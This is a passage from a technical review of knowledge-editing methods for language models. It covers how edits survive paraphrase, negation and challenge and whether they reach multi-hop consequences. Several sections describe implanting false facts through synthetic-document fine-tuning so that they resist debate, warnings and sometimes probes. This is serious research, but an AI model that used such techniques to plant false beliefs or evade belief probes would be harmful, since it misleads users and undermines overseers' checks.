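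Liu and colleagues' method, Self-Edit, doesn't need triples. The model writes questions about the event and answers them with the description in the prompt. Fine-tuning then teaches it to recite the description before it answers, even when the description is no longer in the prompt. With 59 events, the most that fit into the prompt, Self-Edit scored 0.523 on agreement, compared with 0.495 for putting the descriptions in the prompt. But Self-Edit was poor at recognizing questions that the event leaves open. Its F1 score for answering "I don't know", which combines the share of such questions it caught with how often it was right to say so, was only 0.31.

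### Long texts

A mathematical derivation, a program or a biography has no single object. ROME would have to find one value at one token that makes the model write the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, given the tokens before them:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If an edit makes each token 99% likely, the model has a 98% chance of writing a two-token name correctly but only a 37% chance of writing a 100-token text exactly.

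*AnyEdit* (2025) splits the text into chunks and edits them one after another, so each edit has to control only a short stretch. Each edit can use an existing locate-then-edit method. The paper reports an average improvement of 21.5% in editing accuracy over other methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B.

*AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that AnyEdit's fixed-length chunks can cut through a logical step. It instead looks for natural boundaries by measuring how strongly new text changes the model's predictions, and reports better results on mathematical reasoning, code and stories. Even if a model reproduced a text perfectly, that would not prove that it uses the content when it answers other questions.

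### General and specific knowledge

Many other beliefs depend on general ones. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes general beliefs harder to edit. They used 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters and had GPT-4o arrange knowledge of biology, economics, history and physics into three levels. For the DNA double helix, the top level covers what it is, the middle level covers how it changed molecular biology, and the bottom level covers its influence on particular fields such as forensic science.

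Luo and colleagues tested edits that each change one fact, such as the date of the double helix's discovery from 1953 to 1955. For each edit, they gave AlphaEdit between 1 and 10,000 examples built around the same fact, then tested the model with four-choice questions. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, a method for making models forget, which they adapted to teach the new fact.

They conclude that general knowledge is hardest to change and that edits to specific knowledge can reach near-perfect accuracy with fewer examples. Their graphs don't support this. The accuracies they plot for the three levels are between about 20% and 24%, below the 25% that random guessing would get. The levels are unclear too, since the question of when the double helix was discovered appears at the bottom level in one place and at the top level in another. They also contradict themselves on whether edits spread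 too far mainly from the higher or the lower levels.

They report that small models respond to a few examples, while large ones need more but then preserve other knowledge better. Accuracy on direct questions leveled off or fell as the number of examples grew, and answers to reversed questions barely changed. History was the most resistant of the four subjects. These results have the same problem of low accuracy. For example, with ten examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 25% accuracy using AlphaEdit, which is no better than chance, and 16.7% using LoRA.

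Ge and colleagues offer cleaner evidence, though on older models. They built 99 chains of categories, such as British Shorthair, cat, animal, and edited a specific and a general statement in each. Before editing, all three models gave general statements such as "A cat is a kind of plant" a lower probability than specific ones such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". Less probable statements were harder to insert with fine-tuning and LoRA (correlations of 0.45 to 0.89), but with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J the correlation was close to zero. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because calling cats plants is also a bigger change than calling one breed of cat a dog.

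An edit can change a general belief without changing the specific beliefs that should follow from it. Salehoof and colleagues describe a benchmark, ConceptEdit, on which ROME and MEMIT reliably changed the definition of a concept but rarely changed what the model believed about its instances. An edit to the definition of "mammal" acts on the key for "mammal", and a question about whales may not contain that word. On RelEdit, a later benchmark, a method that retrieves the new definition and puts it in the prompt did better than methods that change the weights.

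### Misconceptions

A misconception is a wrong generalization that can appear in many forms. For example, a model that believes lightning never strikes the same place twice might give bad advice about where to shelter in a storm, or call a lightning rod useless after the first strike. The belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space is easier to edit, because most questions about it name the wall.

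TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common myths, would be a natural test of edits to such beliefs. Luo and colleagues used it only to check for side effects, and found an average accuracy of 76.1% after editing and 76.0% after unlearning. None of their edits targeted the myths, so these scores don't show whether an edit could correct one.

Some of the closest work outside medicine concerns stereotypes, which are also generalizations without a fixed subject. Salehoof and colleagues describe BiasEdit, which trains learned editors to make a model equally likely to produce stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wordings. This target is clear, but meeting it does not necessarily make the model's beliefs true. FAST's developers warn that enforcing equality between groups can damage correct knowledge, for instance by making the model treat "mom" and "dad" as biologically equivalent.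 Editing a factual myth would raise a similar problem, because an operator has to correct the generalization without losing the cases in which it holds.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have a more basic problem with misconceptions, which can be worded in many ways that don't share a subject key. An edit keyed to "lightning" would miss a question about "a bolt from a thundercloud" and could affect true statements about lightning.

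Outdated function calls in code models also lack a shared key, and training extra matrices worked far better for them than these three methods. Training extra matrices may also work better for misconceptions, but a misconception, unlike a function call, usually has no single correct replacement and can't be checked by a program.

| Kind of belief | Best evidence | How reliably an edit changes it | Main weakness |
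|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure single fact | CounterFact tests, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* | Usually, for the edited wording and close paraphrases | Later fine-tuning may erase it |
| Well-known single fact | Ma and colleagues on Llama-2 | Usually for the edited wording, less often for paraphrases | The old answer survives in other wordings |
| Commonsense judgment | Gupta and colleagues on GPT-2 XL | 36% to 88% of errors, depending on dataset and edited token | Synonyms and supporting reasons often don't follow |
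| Event | Peng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Hardly ever with triples or plain fine-tuning, partly with Self-Edit | The edit has to reach many facts, some with no new answer |
| Long text | *AnyEdit*, Tian and colleagues | Better in chunks than as a single edit | Chunks can break up the logic of the text |
| Definition of a concept | ConceptEdit, as described by Salehoof and colleagues | Reliably for the definition, poorly for its instances | Questions about instances need not produce the edited key |
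| Misconception outside medicine | Indirect, from stereotypes and outdated function calls | Unclear | Its many expressions share no key |

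## Does a correction survive rewording, follow-up questions and challenge?

Edits made with locate-then-edit methods usually survive a paraphrase. They often fail when the prompt mentions the old answer, when the question contains "not", or when a task depends on the fact without asking for it. Training on many documents that state the new fact produces beliefs that hold up much better, even when someone argues against them, unless the new fact contradicts basic knowledge.

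For an operator who has changed the prime minister from Sunak to Starmer, the tests look like this, from mild to severe:

| Test | Example | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Who leads the British government? | The edit depends on the exact wording |
| Preceding text | A short biography of Rishi Sunak, then "The UK's prime minister is" | The old answer can still win |
| Negation | "The UK's prime minister is not" | The edit ties the subject to a word, whatever the sentence claims |
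| Task that uses the fact | Draft a guest list for a dinner of the G7 leaders | The model can state the fact but doesn't use it |
| Challenge | "That's wrong, it's still Sunak." | The model gives up the new answer under pressure |

### Text that brings the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited CounterFact facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After edits with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model found the new object more likely than the old one for 84% to 100% of paraphrases. (This is the lenient two-way comparison, and many more paraphrases fail when models answer freely.)

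They then placed one of three kinds of text before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that names it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" If the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old one after such text, they call the edit superficial. The table shows how often Llama-3 returned to the old answer, in percent:

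| Method | Summary of old answer | Old answer repeated | Question naming old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

Xie and colleagues built the test set from prompts that had already brought the old answer back after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so the rates cover only difficult cases and are not shares of all edits. The selection did not use AlphaEdit, yet AlphaEdit has the highest rates in two of the three columns. The ranking of methods changes with the model. With a summary of the old answer, MEMIT's rate was 35% in Qwen2.5-7B and 74% in Qwen2.5-14B.

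Every edit replaced a true fact that the model knew. The results therefore apply best to outdated beliefs, which a model also learned from many documents, and less to errors that were only guesses. The text placed before the question is also realistic, because a user who pastes in a 2023 news article about Sunak and then asks about the prime minister creates much the same prompt.

### Which parts of the model restore it?

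Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the prompt alone and with text before it. They then repeated the run on the prompt alone, but copied in one hidden state from the run with preceding text, much as in causal tracing. Copying a state in the early layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely. Copying a state in the later layers at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

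The logit lens multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the model's output matrix, which gives the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. It showed that in roughly layers 5 to 15, the preceding text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer still ranked below it. One likely reason for the weakening is that earlier words change the subject's key, so the edited matrix returns less of the new value.

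The old answer gains strength in the later layers, through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A few heads in the later layers pushed the prediction at the end of the prompt towards the old answer, while the feed-forward parts pushed against it. When Xie and colleagues switched these heads off in Llama-3 after ROME edits, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36% and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. Results for MEMIT and the two Qwen models were similar. In every case the old answer remained more likely than the new one, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

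They also looked inside the heads. If W is a head's output matrix and x its input, singular value decomposition writes the output as

Wx = Σ λᵢuᵢ, with λᵢ = σᵢvᵢᵀx

The directions uᵢ are fixed, and the input only determines how much of each the head adds. In one head in layer 31, the 5% of directions that most favored the old answer were enough to put it among the top five tokens in 63% of cases. The new answer was among the top five in 2% of cases, but the comparison is biased because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the old answer. Removing the top 10% of these directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

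These results don't show whether the heads recall the old answer from the weights or copy it from the preceding text, which names it. A control in which the text names a third answer would help separate the two. A smaller experiment suggests that recall contributes. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget facts about particular subjects, then searched automatically for text that made it answer again. In the 50 cases they collected, late attention heads were again active, and removing the most influential directions lowered the probability of the forgotten answer from 54% to 29%.

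If the attention heads do recall the old fact, this fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit leaves the old fact in the model and adds a stronger signal on top of it. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change only feed-forward matrices, so they leave these heads unchanged. Xie and colleagues don't propose a remedy.

### Negated questions and true-or-false judgments

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, when the model gives the new answer in places where that answer is wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model should then complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but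 not "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". It should also answer "true" when asked to judge the statement that her mother tongue is English.

These are the results for AlphaEdit in Llama-3, in percent, with an exact match required for the first two columns:

| Dataset | New answer to edited prompt | New answer to negated prompt | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
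| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |

The middle column should be close to zero. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3 gave the new answer to no more than 9% of the negated prompts, whichever method was used. These figures, from Liu and colleagues, don't support their conclusion that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four datasets. The methods do worse on a more lenient measure, which compares the probabilities of the new and old objects. After AlphaEdit, the new object was still more likely than the old one for 78% of these prompts, even though the model usually wrote something else.

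The true-or-false results are also less uniform than Liu and colleagues claim. AlphaEdit's score on Wiki-Counterfact did not drop in Llama-3. But after AlphaEdit's CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 86% of the edited prompts and labelled only 31% of the new facts true. Prior agreement doesn't inflate these scores, because Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. However, they didn't test whether the model now calls the old fact false, so an edited model that says "true" more often to everything would score well.

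The same paper also tests edits with negated sentences. After Llama-3 was edited with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", it still answered "English" when asked for her mother tongue. With AlphaEdit, this happened for 83% of the CounterFact edits. The result is almost inevitable because the negated sentence and its affirmative version are identical up to "Darrieux" and so share a key. The value that makes "English" likely therefore has the same effect whichever words follow.

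Liu and colleagues explain their results by comparing edits to adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Adding faint noise to a picture of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon, though it still looks like a panda. An editing method likewise searches for a small change to the weights that produces a chosen output. The search rewards the new answer on prompts where it is right but hardly penalizes it on prompts where it is wrong, so the change may exploit a shortcut instead of the meaning of the sentence.

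The tests fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the paper gives no negation scores for unedited models. If Llama-3 already completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" before the edit, "English" after the edit would only show that the new fact behaves like an ordinary one. The true-or-false results are better evidence of a shortcut, since an unedited model can often judge facts it knows.

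Other researchers describe a similar problem as over-fitting to the edit target. The search for the new value keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new object, and the model can end up producing that object in response to almost any question about the subject. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Zhang and colleagues attribute failures on multi-hop questions to over-fitting. Liu and colleagues also tested that paper's version of MEMIT, MEMIT-LTI, but it did little to improve how the model handled negation. On CounterFact, Llama-3 edited with MEMIT-LTI gave the new answer to 67% of negated prompts, compared with 69% for ordinary MEMIT, and classified 54% of the new facts as true, compared with 65%.

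### Belief depth

A model that recognizes a new fact may still fail to use it when writing a recipe or a program. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures belief depth, which has three parts. Generality means the model uses the fact in related tasks. Robustness means it keeps the belief when it reasons for longer or when someone challenges it. The third part is whether the model's internal states for the new fact resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training.

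They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fall into four classes:

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
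| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers wrote several paragraphs on each fact, covering its background, reasons and consequences, and compared three ways of making the model believe the fact.

**Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the one that worked best.

For AlphaEdit, the researchers turned each clause of the description into a sentence with a subject, an old object and a new object, and edited the model with all of these sentences.

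**Synthetic document fine-tuning.** For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, that all treat the fact as true. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model being edited on both with LoRA. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

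### Using the fact without naming it

One of the false facts is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. They didn't ask for the baking temperature in any of these tasks, but a model that believed the false fact would use that fact in its answers. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear cases.

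Prompting and document training led the model to use most of the implanted facts, except for egregious ones, but AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so. One false fact was that traders unconsciously set prices according to Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted model and the document-trained model both said yes and cited the invented Fibonacci research. The model edited with AlphaEdit weighed both sides and never mentioned that research.

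The variety of the documents accounted for much of the difference. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. These models answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but they used the fact much less in indirect tasks. This may help explain why edits built around one sentence so often fail to generalize. The varied documents were all in English, but the model trained on them gave the false answers just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

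Document training also makes the model bring up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. After training on false claims about the ALS drug Relyvrio, a model asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy might mention the drug. Mixing web text into the training documents reduced this, as did starting each document with a special marker that the model reads but doesn't learn to write. The marker teaches the model to bring up the fact mainly when the marker comes first. The final models still mentioned their implanted facts somewhat more than the original model did.

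### Scrutiny, debate and evidence

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the belief over four turns of conversation.

One of the false facts was that Kansas voters passed an amendment in 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when in reality they rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both gave the correct outcome of the vote. The document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

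Prompted models often abandoned their beliefs under pressure, while document-trained models kept most of theirs and sometimes tried to convince their opponent. Egregiously false facts were the exception. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning barely affected the beliefs either. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. It switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the beliefs were as strong or stronger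 in the larger models.

Authoritative text in the prompt changed models' beliefs much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, document-trained models gave up many of their false beliefs. But a search that returned the false account swayed an unedited model to a similar degree. A true correction might therefore survive a user who simply insists that it's wrong, but fail when a search returns an outdated page.

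The persistence of these beliefs is also dangerous when the documents contain an error. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying its content was false, and the models still came to believe the facts about as strongly as they did without the notice, except for the egregious ones. When a wrong answer would cause harm, models trained on documents also stuck to the subtle false facts, and to those about events before the cutoff, much more than a model that was only told to pretend they were true.

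### Do the model's internal states change too?

A model could repeat a fact under pressure and still represent it as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied them to the implanted facts. After prompting or document training, the probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, again with the exception of egregious facts.

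In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one Llama 3.1 8B model. They trained new probes to separate the implanted false facts from true ones, leaving out one fact at a time and testing on it. The probes caught most of the false facts, but among those implanted by training on documents, they missed all the facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

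A probe that flags a fact as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of this style instead.

### Would a true correction hold better?

All 24 facts were false, whereas an operator wants to implant true ones. A true correction agrees with the rest of what the model has learned, so an opponent in a debate would find fewer contradictions to point out, and the egregious facts show how much those matter.

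However, how easily a model accepts a fact depends on what it already believes, which may differ from the truth. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable each false fact was to the unedited model, compared with the true one. This relative probability predicted how well document training worked, with an r² near 0.6 for most measures. When a model has a firm false belief, it assigns the truth a low probability, so the truth could be as hard to implant as a false fact. Outdated beliefs may be easier to correct, because a 2023 text that names Sunak as prime minister doesn't contradict a change of government in 2024. The facts about events after the training cutoff are the most similar to outdated beliefs, and they held best. But many of them were only denials of a surprising event, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the unedited model often agreed with them already.

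The 20 true facts in the probing experiment were controls for the probe and don't show how well true beliefs withstand a challenge. Huang and colleagues challenged true corrections, and Llama-3-8B mostly kept those made with ROME and MEMIT, but the researchers didn't test false facts for comparison.

AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for single facts, while Slocum and colleagues had to edit long sentences, such as one that gave the exact margin of the Kansas vote and called it surprisingly narrow. The model couldn't connect the claims to one another when the sentences had less context, but adding context meant that the key at the end of the subject also reflected the surrounding words. Claims from one story also tend to share a subject, and therefore a key. Using more rewordings of each claim brought no consistent improvement, but this doesn't show how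 AlphaEdit would do with the central claim alone.

The two other studies gave AlphaEdit single facts, the format it was made for. The edited models still favored the old answer in many of Xie and colleagues' difficult cases and got many of Liu and colleagues' true-or-false questions wrong. The long descriptions are therefore probably not the only reason for AlphaEdit's poor results, although neither study tested whether an edited model could use a fact in a practical task.

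## Does a correction reach the conclusions that follow from it?

Corrections mostly don't reach the conclusions that follow from them. An edited model usually gives the new fact when asked for it, but fails most questions that combine it with another fact. Letting the model write out its reasoning helps somewhat. For some consequences, it isn't clear what the right answer would be.

An operator who replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as prime minister changes one triple. The model's other answers then fall into three groups:

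| | Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | Where was the British prime minister born? | London instead of Southampton |
| Must change | Who is married to the British prime minister? | Victoria Starmer instead of Akshata Murty |
| Must stay | Where was Rishi Sunak born? | Southampton |
| Must stay | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London |
| Left open | Who is the Chancellor of the Exchequer? | A new prime minister may keep the old chancellor or appoint another |
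| Left open | Does Rishi Sunak still lead his party? | Losing the office doesn't settle this |

Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects.

### Questions that chain several facts

Two benchmarks from 2023 remain the standard tests of ripple effects. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, a set of questions that each require two to four facts from Wikidata. One question is where the employer of the creator of *WALL-E* has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits then make James Watt the film's creator and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the model should now answer "Beijing".

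Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a chain counts as solved if the model gets any of them right. They tested 3,000 chains with false facts and 1,868 with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new head of government. These are the results, in percent, for GPT-J edited for one chain at a time. Without an edit, the model is scored on the old answers.

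| Method | False facts: edited fact | False facts: chain | False facts: chain, steps written out | Real changes: edited fact | Real changes: chain | Real changes: chain, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
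| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The unedited model knew every fact in these chains but solved only about 40% of them, so that figure, not 100%, is the baseline for the edited models. MEMIT cut the score to about a sixth, and making many edits at once lowered it further. When all 1,868 real changes were edited into GPT-J with MEMIT, the model solved no chains, even with the steps written out.

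In 2024 the researchers corrected the set of 3,000 chains because some entries conflicted, so scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable.

The problem persists in newer models. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both methods scored about 7% on false facts in both models. On real changes, they scored about 45% in Llama and 22% in Qwen, but Llama's training data run to the end of 2023 and probably already included many of these changes. Zhong and colleagues had left Vicuna-7B out of this part of their test for the same reason.

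### Six kinds of consequence

The other benchmark, RippleEdits, covers more than chains. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish six kinds of question. They illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Kind | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
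| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

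In compositionality I, the edited fact is the first step of the chain, and in compositionality II it is the second.

The benchmark's statistics list 4,000 edits (the abstract gives 5,000). Half are facts that had recently entered Wikidata, and the rest are false facts about random or popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions that the model had been able to answer before the edit. For GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits, the accuracy in percent was:

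| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The last column is direct evidence of damage to other facts about the same subject. The model had answered all these questions correctly before, but after an edit to an unrelated property of the subject it got about six in ten wrong. Aliases caused little trouble, and every model and method scored at least 86.8% on them.

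Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies the two kinds of composition, and *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical generalization. Both can be right, because the answer varies with the editing method. In GPT-2 XL, composition was hardest for MEND, and logical generalization was hardest for ROME and MEMIT. The subject's popularity also matters. In GPT-J edited with ROME, logical generalization worked for 53.8% of questions about random subjects but only 5.5% of those about popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so more has to change.

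Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models and found that only 20% to 27% repeated the model's old answer. The others were wrong in a new way or amounted to "unknown". An edit therefore often disturbs related facts without correcting them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes such unwanted changes mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which can be similar for two facts even when neither follows from the other.

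### Consequences from mined rules

People had to write the relation rules for RippleEdits by hand. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues generated theirs automatically in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (June 2026). A program searched DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, for regularities, and a language model turned these into questions. One rule is that spouses usually share a citizenship, so if an edit changes the British actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship to Australian, the model's answers should also give her husband's citizenship as Australian.

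The largest reported gap between F1 scores on edited facts and on the facts they entail was about 24 points. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the expected one. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on entailed ones. With ROME, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 10.2 and 6.1. With KN, which changes individual neurons, GPT-2 XL scored higher on entailed facts (14.3) than on edited ones (1.3).

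This is weak evidence about ripple effects. The fine-tuned GPT-2 Large gave the exact edited answer only 7.5% of the time, so most edits had failed before their ripple effects could be tested. The rule about spouses describes a tendency, so Hobson's new citizenship doesn't determine her husband's. The published procedure also builds its questions and answers from DBpedia entries, without a step that inserts the edited fact. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. A GPT-2 model may fail such a question because it never knew the answer, and Moteu Ngoli and colleagues give no scores for unedited models that would show whether this happened.

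### Where a model looks up the second fact

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing anything in between, a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined where the two steps happen in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer from part of the prompt, for example if it wrote "Yoko Ono" after just "The spouse of the performer is".

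Researchers studied how models answer questions such as who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. They copied hidden states into a second prompt that makes the model describe the entity those states encode. The state at the last token of "Imagine", or at the matching position in other questions, produced the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, and almost always from the early layers. Attention in the middle layers then carried information about Lennon to the end of the prompt, where "Yoko Ono" emerged in later layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity emerged at layer 9 on average and the final answer between layers 13 and 14. When the model could recall both facts but failed the combined question, the bridge entity emerged only at about layer 12.

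Biran and colleagues suspected that in such cases the model runs out of suitable layers for the second step. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and ran the model from there. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures.

An edit can miss the second step for a similar reason. The question "Who is the prime minister of the country that hosts Wimbledon?" doesn't name the United Kingdom, so the model first has to work out the country, which is the bridge entity. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. In Pythia 6.9B, the tested model closest to GPT-J in size, the bridge entity became readable at the end of the prompt at about layer 11. If GPT-J works similarly, it looks up the prime minister after the edited layers, and a later layer can still supply the old answer, "Sunak".

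The order of the two steps is well supported for unedited models by experiments that read hidden states, block attention and move states back. The repair rates are less informative because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a failure as repaired if any pair worked. They did not test edited models. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports that models retrieve facts about an unnamed subject from deeper feed-forward layers than the usual methods edit. Its method, IFMET, therefore edits both shallow and deep layers, and the paper reports a significant improvement on chained questions.

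Depth can't be the whole explanation, since it would make edits work much better as the first step of a chain than as the second. In the RippleEdits results, the two scores are almost identical for ROME in GPT-2 XL (37.9% and 37.7%), and for MEMIT the second is slightly higher.

*CaKE* (2025) suggests that the first step can go wrong because the edit leaves only a weak signal for the new object. In one case, an edit changes the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews to British, so the model should name London as the capital of his country. After edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the signal for "United Kingdom" inside the model was much weaker than after an edit with CaKE, which trains the model on two-step questions. One possible reason is that MEMIT and AlphaEdit search for a value that makes the model write the new object, which need not help later layers look up facts about that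 object. CaKE also improved results on longer chains and for edits at any position in the chain, while IFMET struggled with chains of four facts.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem with layers. Once it has written "Wimbledon takes place in the United Kingdom", the country's name is part of the text and passes through every layer, so it can produce the edited key.

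In Zhong and colleagues' tests, ROME's score on false facts rose from 7.4% to 19.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning steps. Writing out steps did not help the unedited model on these questions, so the improvement probably comes from better access to the edited facts rather than better reasoning in general. On real changes, MEND rose from 16.0% to 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. MEMIT still reached only 4.8%, although the model recalled every edited fact when asked for it directly.

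GPT-J could do better if it received the right fact at each step. Zhong and colleagues built a system, MeLLo, that stores the corrections as text and doesn't change the weights. The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers the first. A retrieval program then finds the stored correction closest to that question, and the model checks whether it contradicts the answer before going on to the next question. When the store held only one chain's corrections, GPT-J solved 38.9% of the chains with false facts and 85.9% of those with real changes. When it held the corrections for all the chains, the scores fell to 14.2% and 30.7%, partly because the program has to find every relevant correction among thousands.

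Writing out its reasoning can also lead a model back to the old fact. Xie and colleagues found that text naming the old answer often restores it after an edit, and a model can produce such text itself, for example by writing "Rishi Sunak became prime minister in 2022" as a reasoning step. Shi and colleagues describe a related problem with corrections in the prompt, where the new fact conflicts with what the model has learned and the reasoning drifts away from the correction. It is harder to say how often this happens after a weight edit. Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning rarely overturned an implanted belief, but they implanted it by training on thousands of documents, which is a much stronger intervention than a ROME edit.

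A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps. If a user asks for the prime minister's nationality, a model that still has Sunak as prime minister will correctly answer "British". *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is correct too.

### Planning the steps outside the model

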